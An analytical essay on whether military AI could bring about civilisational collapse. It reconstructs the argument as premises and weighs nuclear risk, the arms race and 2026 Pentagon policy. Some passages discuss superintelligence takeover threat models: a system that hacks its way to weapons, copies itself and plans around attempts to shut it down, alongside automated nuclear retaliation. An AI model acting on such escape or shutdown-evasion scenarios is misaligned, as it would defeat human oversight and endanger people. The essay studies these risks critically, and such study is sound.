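# Could military AI bring about civilisational collapse within decades? What the argument needs to show

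## What the claim says and the background it needs

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that armed forces develop or use, for anything from scheduling supplies to choosing targets. Armed forces have used automated weapons for decades. Torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship were used in the Second World War, and dozens of navies have for years had anti-missile guns that can fire without a human command. In the past decade, armed forces have given such machines a wider range of jobs, and people have begun to worry that states competing to automate their forces will cause a war large enough to wreck civilisation.

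### A weak claim and a strong one

In its weak form, the claim is only that military AI raises the probability of a catastrophic war. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) hold a version of it in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They think the main danger lies in how AI interacts with nuclear weapons, and they doubt that autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a further human decision) could alone kill on a global scale in the near future. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) took a similar position in its 2025 yearbook. According to Connected to India's *Study says use of AI enhances nuclear conflict risk due to miscommunication*, SIPRI was concerned that AI makes nuclear conflict more likely through misunderstanding or technical accident.

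The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a more guarded version of the claim, from a February 2026 meeting of over 60 specialists. The participants did not agree on whether AI will make the nuclear domain safer or more dangerous. They did agree that the risk varies greatly with how the AI is used, so some uses could raise the danger while others lower it.

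The strong form of the claim is that the AI arms race will end in mass destruction and that civilisation will collapse within decades. In this race, rival states speed up military or frontier AI because each fears the other will get ahead. *A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 essay in the Harvard International Review, comes close. Its thesis is that rivalry between the United States and China pushes both to rush a technology neither can control, and that this could lead to human extinction. But its wording is "may well" rather than "will", and its only timescale comes from a survey in which half of AI experts expected human-level AI within 40 years.

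The weak and strong forms of the claim need different evidence. The weak form holds if military AI raises the probability of catastrophe by any amount, even from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. The strong form is a forecast that a specific outcome has a high probability of happening by a set date. A person can consistently accept the weak form and reject the strong one, and a record of faulty targeting or near misses supports the weak form far more than the strong one.

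### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

Writers on the subject also define disaster differently. For Maas and colleagues, a global catastrophe is an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They chose that figure from within a range Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic had suggested earlier, in which 10,000 deaths might be too few to qualify, while 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would count. Under the economic criterion, a war that severely disrupted world trade could qualify with comparatively few deaths.

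One million people is about one in 8,000 of those now alive. The Covid-19 pandemic killed several million even by the lowest counts, yet governments, power grids and food markets kept working. So a global catastrophe can happen without anything like civilisational collapse. Collapse is the breakdown, across most of the world, of the institutions and supply systems that most people need to survive. It has no agreed death toll and may or may not be reversible.

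Extinction, the death of every human being, is a much more severe outcome than collapse. Some scholars whom Maas and colleagues cite expect the species to survive even a nuclear war that ends civilisation and kills more than 90 per cent, or even more than 99.99 per cent, of humanity. A loss of exactly 99.99 per cent would leave roughly 800,000 people. Other scholars reply that such a remnant might die out slowly, or rebuild something much worse. This dispute concerns what happens after collapse, so evidence of an arms race can't settle it.

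Arguments about military AI often shift from one of these outcomes to another. The Harvard International Review essay is a clear example. It starts with great-power rivalry, military uses such as autonomous weapons and nuclear command, and the pressure to cut corners on safety. By the middle, it has moved to a machine more intelligent than people that wipes out life on Earth while pursuing a harmless goal its makers gave it, such as curing Alzheimer's disease. That scenario may deserve worry, but it doesn't depend on military use of AI, so evidence that states compete and that armies are adopting AI lends it little support.

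People make a similar but less obvious leap with nuclear weapons, from "a warhead might go off" to "a nuclear war" to "the end of civilisation". A single warhead on a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, which may still fall short of the one-million threshold. A few dozen warheads could easily exceed it. Whether collapse would follow depends on facts about climate, harvests and trade that have nothing to do with AI.

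### What armed forces do with AI in 2026

Much of military AI's work is processing text and images. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and maps in one display. It processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to US officials cited in UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. In Ukraine, where both sides use AI to process data and select targets, AI analysed more than 50,000 front-line video streams each month and marked the targets it found on a map, the former deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko told the BBC, as Arab News reported in September 2026.

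Militaries use the same tools for targeting. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Another official quoted by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, said that the number of Maven users had doubled since January. With systems such as Habsora and Lavender, Israeli analysts reportedly went from identifying about 50 targets a year in Gaza to as many as 100 a day.

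Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the US campaign, insists that humans make every final decision about what to shoot. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review each target that meaningful control is hard to ensure. He also thinks leaders have confused speed with victory. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still hitting US forces in the region.

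On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Counts of the dead run from 156 to at least 168, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* sets out a chain of failures described by officials. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not linked to that database. Nobody caught the error during the hurried, AI-assisted process that followed. No available evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself.

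Minab is about 6,000 times too small to count as a global catastrophe. It is relevant to the argument because it shows how stale data can move quickly past people who were supposed to check it. An error of that kind could do global damage only if it led to the use of a far more destructive weapon.

Drones are the most visible use of military AI, and the one people most readily confuse with autonomy. Most discussion of autonomous weapons concerns systems that, once activated, find and attack targets without human intervention. Drones capable of this have reportedly flown in Ukraine, though Maas and colleagues found it hard to establish whether anyone had used them in that mode. Cheap conventional drones with human pilots can also do strategic damage, including to nuclear forces. Over several months Ukraine smuggled more than 100 attack drones into Russia, and on 1 June 2025 it launched them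 at several airbases. According to SIPRI (2026), the operation, known as Spider's Web, reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers.

Since 2023 diplomats have turned some of their attention from autonomous weapons to decision support, meaning software that sorts information, proposes options or drafts plans for a commander who then decides. The Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026. Its GenAI.mil portal gives staff access to large language models (AI systems trained on text that produce text, analysis and plans on request) from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Maven is spreading into supply chains, force readiness, budgeting and simulation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Much military AI is similarly routine, so an argument that treats every contract for it as a step towards catastrophe will greatly overcount such steps.

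### Deterrence and the control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states rely on deterrence, meaning that each tries to prevent an attack by making retaliation certain enough and destructive enough that no rival would think an attack worthwhile. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had until then been to win wars, and that from then on it had to be to avert them. Ankit Panda, who quotes Brodie in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, adds that in practice nuclear-armed states still ask their forces to do much besides deter.

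Deterrence works only if a state can still retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability called second-strike capability. If a state has 200 warheads and its rival could destroy 190 of them in a surprise attack, ten would remain. If each of those can kill hundreds of thousands of people, the rival stands to lose millions, so the attack makes no sense even though it would be a success in ordinary military terms. States protect their second-strike capability by putting missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, on mobile launchers, or in hardened silos. Much of this protection depends on hiding, so a technology that is good at finding things could matter a great deal even if it had no role in launching weapons.

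Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures that a state uses to monitor its nuclear weapons, order their use and release them. Satellites and radars scan for incoming missiles, analysts interpret the sensor data, a leader decides how to respond, and communication links carry any launch order to the crews. The system must also prevent anyone from launching without authority. Its make-up varies by country. Britain's system directs only submarines, while China's also directs land-based forces.

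The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting listed eight areas where AI can enter this system: weapons research, monitoring and early warning, advice to leaders, war planning, communications, maintenance, the training and supply of forces, and the direction of the forces themselves. An AI with authority to launch is the extreme case of the last category. The participants thought that research was among the less risky uses and that advice to decision-makers was potentially an extreme risk. They also assumed that some parts of the system already use AI. "AI in nuclear command" can therefore describe a program that predicts when a part will fail, or one used to inform a president whether an attack is under way.

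### The arsenals, and the end of New START

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The estimates below are SIPRI's for January 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile includes deployed warheads and those in storage that a state could bring into use. The total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
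|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | nil or negligible | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | nil or negligible | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | nil or negligible | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, and nearly all of these are Russian or American, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). This number matters more than the world total for the danger of a hasty or mistaken launch. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) estimates that the usable stockpile has the explosive power of more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs.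 That is about 14 per warhead. The usable stockpile has grown every year since 2017, but by only 473 warheads in total. China's is growing fastest, but even if it reached 1,000 warheads in 2030, it would be about a quarter the size of either the Russian or the American stockpile today.

No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. New START, the last one to do so, expired on 5 February 2026. It had held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. SIPRI's deployed figures are higher partly because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead. The two countries had been under binding caps of some kind for more than half a century, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) noted. The treaty had weakened before it expired. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia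 suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits.

Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They opened no negotiations on weapon numbers, and Trump told Reuters afterwards that a deal would be very hard to reach, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.

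Some older safeguards remain. The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches, and each runs a 24-hour centre for urgent messages. The United States used its centre on 11 September 2001 to assure Russia that the US alert was not aimed at it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that China has a launch-notification agreement with Russia but almost no comparable arrangements with the United States.

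## Setting the argument out as premises

The strong form of the claim packs several separate statements into one sentence. Written out in order, they are:

1. Rival states are racing to build military or frontier AI, each because it fears the other will get ahead.
2. The race puts AI into roles where its failure, or its success, can start a war or widen one.
3. At least one route leads from those roles to mass destruction.
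4. The destruction is large enough to cause civilisational collapse.
5. Nobody stops the process in time, and the survivors don't recover.
6. All of this happens within the stated period, such as the next 30 years.

If all six premises are true, the conclusion follows. Each premise takes the earlier ones as given. For example, the premise that the destruction would be large enough assumes that the destruction has happened and concerns only its size. The second premise includes the word "success" because military AI can be dangerous even when it works as intended. Software that reliably finds a rival's missile submarines, for instance, threatens the rival's second-strike capability.

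The fifth premise contains two claims, one about intervention before or during the disaster and one about recovery after it. A country that restores power and food deliveries within a month hasn't collapsed, so any claim about collapse must include some failure of recovery. But only the claim that civilisation would never return requires showing that recovery fails permanently.

The weak form of the claim needs neither a race nor a collapse, and it sets no date.

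In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took three arguments that play down the danger of AI from interviews and opinion pieces, and rewrote each as numbered premises. They aimed for a plausible version of each argument rather than any one critic's exact view. In any such reconstruction, the original writer might reject a premise that someone else has supplied.

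### The arms race in Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) ends its section on the military AI arms race with a short invented story that comes close to a complete route from military AI to collapse. Armed forces ask AI systems for advice and find it better than their own. A new weapon then cuts the warning time before an attack, so commanders reluctantly let the machines control retaliation. Every side would prefer less automation, but none trusts the others to hold back. A system then mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back at once. The other side's systems retaliate, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began.

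| Premise | Their version | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Race | Competition makes states automate even when all would prefer not to | They argue for the motive and assume the race |
| 2. Dangerous roles | Combat becomes too fast for people, so AI gets command and retaliation | They argue for it |
| 3. Route | A false alarm sets off automated attacks and counter-attacks | They argue for it, mostly by analogy |
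| 4. Collapse | The war has "devastating consequences for both sides" | They assume that the damage is large enough |
| 5. No rescue | People can't follow the exchange in time to stop it | They argue that intervention fails and leave out recovery |
| 6. Period | None | They give no date |

The evidence offered for the race is mainly about adoption. In 2020, an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot 5-0 in simulated dogfights, and a drone in Libya probably attacked retreating forces without human oversight. Israel used an AI-guided drone swarm in 2021. These cases show that armed forces want the technology, but they don't show that fear of a rival drives them.

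To explain the motive, Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Cold War and offer a hypothetical choice. Leaders who see a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they hold back might accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. The result depends heavily on the invented figures, since few leaders would accept that risk if holding back meant only a 20 per cent chance of defeat.

Their case for the second premise is the most developed. Sensors produce more data than officers can read, so armed forces use AI to read it. Decisions then come faster, which leaves people further behind and makes it more tempting to hand more of the work to AI. The main real example is MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program revealed by a leak in 2014. It was meant to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and the leak suggested that it might one day launch counter-attacks too. The program is a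 real step towards automatic retaliation, but it is still far from automatic nuclear launch.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on two comparisons for the route itself. One is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of share value vanished in minutes. They call the military equivalent a "flash war", and they acknowledge that the market soon recovered. The crash shows that interacting programs can escape their owners' control. But trading algorithms are designed to interact all day, while opposing armies' weapons interact only when the armies meet.

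The other comparison is with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. On this argument, an AI in his place might have set off a nuclear war. The argument also includes other routes to war. Leaders may go to war more readily if they expect to lose machines instead of soldiers, a country may retaliate against the wrong suspect after a cyberattack, or both sides may misjudge who is stronger.

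The argument is missing the step from war to collapse. The military section opens by mentioning wars that could grow into an existential threat, but it doesn't estimate deaths or discuss climate, harvests or trade. The closest it comes to describing collapse is a quotation from Einstein about fighting World War IV with sticks and stones. Swoboda and colleagues complain that people on both sides of the debate blur "catastrophic" and "existential" risk, and they cite this work as one example. That is a little unfair, because the work's introduction defines existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. But the military section never connects the war it describes to that definition.

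None of this refutes Hendrycks and colleagues, who ask what could go wrong and describe the dangers as serious but not insurmountable. Their section makes a reasonable case for the weak claim. Anyone who cites it for the strong claim has to show separately that civilisation would collapse, that it would fail to recover, and that this would happen within decades.

### A race to superintelligence

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing towards superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work.

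Their version of the first premise is conditional, because they doubt that China is racing but fear that American talk of a race could push it into one. For the second premise, they argue that a race would shorten decision times and might tempt a weaker state to automate nuclear launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. They acknowledge that several governments have given assurances against this. On the route to war, they give reasons on both sides, including why a state might not attack a rival's AI programme.

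From there the argument splits in two. The war "might turn nuclear", but they don't say how a nuclear war would cause civilisation to collapse. Loss of control could lead directly to extinction, which would make the question of recovery irrelevant. That outcome depends on whether superintelligence arrives, whether its goals conflict with ours and whether anyone can stop it. They argue at length that people could not simply unplug it.

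The dates Rendall and colleagues give are for the technology. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. That is not a forecast of war or collapse by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues state that none of their scenarios is a foregone conclusion.

### Pathways and barriers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a more systematic way to find missing steps. It describes a possible disaster as a pathway with several stages: a hazardous process involving AI has effects in the real world, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, preservation or recovery fails, and the loss becomes permanent. Each transition between stages needs its own argument, because evidence for one transition is not evidence for another.

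Applied to a false nuclear alarm, the scheme looks roughly like this:

| Step | What would have to happen | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The error has real effects | Software reports missiles that don't exist, and officers believe it | Error rates, and tests of how officers treat such warnings |
| The effects spread | One side launches and the other answers | Launch procedures, war plans and records of past crises |
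| Intervention fails | Second checks and hotlines come too late | Decision times, and past alarms that people caught |
| Catastrophe follows | Fires, fallout and shortages reach most of the world | Numbers of warheads, likely targets, climate and crop models |
| Recovery fails | Food supply, trade and government don't return | Food stocks, surviving industry and experience of earlier disasters |

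The rows require different kinds of expertise. Someone who has measured how often a warning system fails has no special knowledge of wheat harvests under a darkened sky. A strong result in one row can therefore lead readers to trust the whole argument more than the evidence for the other rows justifies.

A barrier is anything that can break the chain. Sienicki and Sienicki list, among others, testing before deployment, limits on what a system may do, government oversight, intervention during a crisis and the ability to rebuild. One effective barrier is enough to stop a given pathway. But several barriers can fail together if they depend on the same thing. A cyberattack that disables a radar might also cut the line to the other capital, in which case the two safeguards are not independent.

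The order of the stages isn't fixed. Some can happen together, and some pathways skip a stage. The last stage also requires more than the claim about collapse does, because Sienicki and Sienicki are interested in permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A collapse that ended after two centuries would not meet that requirement.

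The scheme is limited because it contains no probabilities and would suit an argument about almost any disaster. Both sides have a burden of proof, though the scheme can seem to put all of it on the person raising the alarm. Someone who says the risk is negligible is making a claim about the same arrows, and has to show that at least one barrier on each pathway is likely to hold.

Many critics argue that people could intervene before a superintelligent AI threatened humanity. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints" argument. People would first have to build the AI, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. At each point they could choose otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues are unconvinced because a superintelligence, once built, could hack its way to weapons, copy itself to other machines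 and plan for attempts to shut it down. They think it would be better to intervene before anyone builds it, but that requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate. They note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

Half of that reply doesn't carry over to ordinary military AI. Warning software that misreads a radar signal won't hide copies of itself or resist being switched off, so the checkpoints argument is stronger here than in the case they examine. The argument is weakest on time, because a government may have years to decide whether to connect software to its missile forces but only minutes to correct the software's mistake. Competition can also lead it to use those years badly.

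### One route and many routes

A single route to collapse requires every premise to hold. If there are five premises, and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about one in three. Detailed scenarios are therefore less probable than they feel, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but can only lower its probability.

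The probability of each step depends on whether the earlier ones have happened. States that race hard, for example, are also more likely to skip tests and distrust each other's hotlines. Treating the steps as independent may therefore give a figure that is too low.

The argument succeeds if any one of the separate routes to collapse holds from start to finish, so a critic has to answer all the serious ones. Refuting the false-alarm story, for example, does not rule out collapse through a deliberate first strike.

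But a longer list of routes doesn't always make the case stronger, because routes can overlap. If a cyberattack causes a false alarm that prompts a first strike, the resulting war could be listed under cyberattacks, false alarms and first strikes, but it should count only once. Many routes also share their later steps. Every route through nuclear war depends on the same facts about smoke, harvests and trade. If a nuclear war would not bring down civilisation, none of these routes leads to collapse, however many ways AI could start such a war.

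### Added risk

Much of the danger of nuclear war would remain if every army stopped using AI. The claim about military AI therefore concerns added risk, which is the probability of collapse with military AI minus the probability without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of collapse over 30 years is 3 per cent without military AI and 4 per cent with it. Military AI then adds one percentage point of risk, and blaming it for the full 4 per cent would overstate its contribution fourfold.

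Writers on the subject often forget to subtract the risk that would exist without AI. Two of the most vivid cases in Hendrycks and colleagues, Petrov's false alarm and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, had nothing to do with AI. During the crisis, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked the captain out of it. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis between one in three and even. These cases are evidence of the danger without AI, and they support a claim about added risk only if AI would make such close calls more frequent or remove the person who objected. Hendrycks and colleagues do argue the second point in Petrov's case, and that is the part worth testing.

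AI could also lower the risk, for example by correctly identifying a false alarm. Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI might help to monitor arms agreements and might be less prone than people to the misperceptions that lead to war.

The comparison depends on what "without military AI" means. For diplomats considering a treaty, it may mean a world in which all the major powers hold back, while for one government deciding alone it means a world in which its rivals carry on. The added risk could be large in the first comparison and small in the second.

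The time limit also matters. Rendall and colleagues regard it as a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. If they are right, then over an unlimited future a nuclear war would probably happen with or without AI, and AI could mainly change when. If AI brought a war forward from 2150 to 2045, that would greatly increase the risk over the next three decades without changing the risk over two centuries.

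### From "could" to "will"

Hendrycks and colleagues write "could" and "may" almost throughout, which suits their purpose. A reader would be wrong to string such sentences together and conclude that the disaster will happen. A chain of possible steps shows at most that the outcome is possible, and sometimes not even that, because the steps can conflict. For example, AI may make submarines easier to find and may also help them hide, but a forecast can't assume the full effect of both.

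An argument can legitimately move from "could" to "will probably" because a small chance each year can become a large one over enough years. But it needs an estimate of the yearly chance, and a reason to think that chance won't fall as armed forces learn from accidents and governments agree on limits. Describing how a war might start doesn't provide that estimate or that reason.

Showing that collapse could happen is still enough for some purposes. Homeowners insure against fire without expecting one. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that, given what is at stake, ignoring the danger would be foolish even for someone who thinks the fears are probably unfounded. That is a good argument for precautions, but it gives no reason to think collapse is more likely.

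### The charge that nobody has named a mechanism

The most common general objection is that people who predict disaster never say how it would happen. This objection had some basis, even in the writing of people who were worried. In *great power conflict*, a 2021 forum post now marked as no longer endorsed, Zach Stein-Perlman imagined a catastrophic war in 2030 or 2040 and guessed that AI and other new technology had probably caused it. Stein-Perlman then asked, "But how?" and reported finding almost nothing written on the question.

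Other sceptics think people fear the wrong thing. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon, but warns that there is bad news too. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom. But his doubts are about extinction, and military AI might do its worst damage through nuclear war, so a person could agree with him entirely and still worry about AI in a warning centre.

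The charge is now out of date as a complaint about how a war might start, because a false alarm that sets off automated retaliation is a mechanism, and armed forces can test parts of it. The charge has more force against the later premises, where writers tend to call the outcome "devastating" without saying what would follow. Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar view of the objection that such scenarios are science fiction. They agree that some stories contain more detail than the evidence warrants, but point out that researchers have studied how failures spread through closely linked systems for reasons unrelated to AI. That research makes the spread of a failure credible, but it doesn't show that civilisation could never recover.

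Superintelligence is the hardest case. Rendall and colleagues quote the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that by hypothesis we cannot yet conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

The reply is right that a risk can exist before anyone can describe it. But the virus example helps less than it seems to, because people had watched epidemics empty towns long before anyone had seen a virus, so they knew roughly how bad the danger was. There is no comparable record of wars started by AI, let alone by superintelligence. Without a known mechanism or a record, a supporter of the argument can reasonably say that the risk may be real, but has little basis for giving it a probability and even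 less for giving it a date.

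## Whether states are racing, and whether arms races lead to war

The argument's first premise is that rival states are racing because they fear each other. Proof that armies are adopting AI is not enough to establish this. An army that buys software to save staff time is modernising rather than racing, even if its generals cite China as the reason.

### What would count as a race

Michael Wallace, a political scientist, gave a strict definition of an arms race in 1979. Two or more countries of roughly comparable strength must raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and they must do it because of each other and not for domestic reasons. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons,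 applies this definition to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

Spending is a poor measure of software, though. A defence ministry can connect a commercial language model to its planning systems for less than the price of a few fighter aircraft, which would hardly change its total budget. So it also matters how quickly armed forces put new AI into service, whether they cut testing to do so, and whether each side's officials justify their choices by pointing to the other. Such official statements need to be read with care. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, regards most declarations of an "arms race" as political rhetoric used to press for more spending or to criticise whoever is in office.

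### The American evidence

The clearest evidence that states are racing comes from the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In its "AI-first" strategy, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins". He tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI's behaviour matches what people intend.

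Hegseth's orders call for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of the projects he launches would use AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. In October he asked an army audience to tell him "which rules can be signed away", according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). He expected the Pentagon to be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in the years after.

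These statements are strong evidence of haste and of pressure on testing. They don't show that anyone has fielded an untested weapon, since the board can't waive tests that Congress requires. They are weaker evidence that rivalry with another state is the motive, because Hegseth's memo refers to "adversaries" but never names China, and it attributes the pace of the race to innovation in America's own private sector. On Wallace's definition, a build-up with domestic causes doesn't count as an arms race.

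Armed forces have cut tests without pressure from a rival. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Ordinary bureaucracy can lead to skipped tests, so a shortened test of an AI system doesn't prove that states are racing, though a race would make such shortcuts more common.

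The money has grown too, at least on paper. In its total request for the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon asks for about 42 per cent more than the year before, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). That is far above Wallace's threshold, but it includes ships, barracks and pay rises. The AI items in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) are:

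| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Government-owned AI computing infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| Classified work on "AI-enabled deterrence" | $2.4 billion |
| Projects launched by the January strategy | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $48.9 billion |

That is 3.4 per cent of a total request of $1.45 trillion. The Pentagon asks for a further $53.6 billion for drones, but more than half of that would pay for logistics and for defences against other countries' drones. The request for one small office that tests autonomous systems rises from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported.

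The $54.6 billion is a request rather than current spending, and Congress had approved none of the extra money by mid-October. The administration wanted $350 billion of the total through a special procedure, and the House had proposed $60 billion, mostly for munitions and current wars, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that Senate appropriators offered $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems through the ordinary budget, including $3 billion for the small office. The $3 billion would still be about 13 times the office's current budget.

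### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also requires the Pentagon's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". This led to a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, which was already a military supplier. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered them too unreliable. When it held to those limits in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that a foreign adversary might exploit, and Anthropic sued. Its competitor OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it had kept similar limits.

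The episode is good evidence that a supplier can lose business by keeping a safety limit, and that a competitor may be ready to take its place. It is poor evidence of an international race, because the firms were competing for an American customer and the dispute was over who decides how the military uses a product. One company gave up business to keep its safety limits, so such limits don't always disappear under pressure.

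### China

The evidence on China is thinner, partly because its armed forces publish less. Chinese military writers have for years described a shift to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used in everything from logistics to command. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for a race. The official figure leaves out some military spending. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study of Chinese procurement records by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University, estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old and covers only the spending they could find in publicly available records.

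In October 2025, Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs an interview podcast, that the current and former Chinese officers he has met want humans "above the loop", supervising systems they only partly trust. People in Washington often assume instead that an authoritarian government will automate more readily because it doesn't trust its own soldiers. Scharre does worry that China's forces might accept less testing because they feel behind, or because Xi Jinping has ordered them to deploy something, but he offers no case in which they have done so.

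A supporter of the first premise therefore has one side's declared policy and some reasonable guesses about the other. A race needs both.

### Adoption, and the effect of calling it a race

Scharre himself thinks this is "clearly not an arms race". He argues that AI is more like electricity than a missile, and that most of its value to a country will come from civilian uses. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 per cent of the total, and in the 2025 interview Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent. He says that although defence leaders call AI their top priority, their budgets show that the F-35 fighter is.

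Scharre instead sees a competition to adopt the technology. Chinese laboratories may be six to twelve months behind American ones, but he estimates that the US military is at least five years behind the laboratories, and perhaps ten. On those estimates, a laboratory lead of a few months is worth little, and the advantage goes to whichever military works out how to use what both can get. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, rejects comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the moon landing on similar grounds, because AI has no end point.

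The 2026 documents weaken this objection but don't defeat it. An AI share of 3.4 per cent would be nearly five times the 2020 figure, though the two counts don't cover the same things. AI spending would still be less than the $71.4 billion the Pentagon wants for nuclear forces. The point about slow adoption depends on how long adoption takes. If the Pentagon does put new models into service within 30 days, a few months' lead in the laboratory starts to matter, and the competition to adopt AI looks much more like a race.

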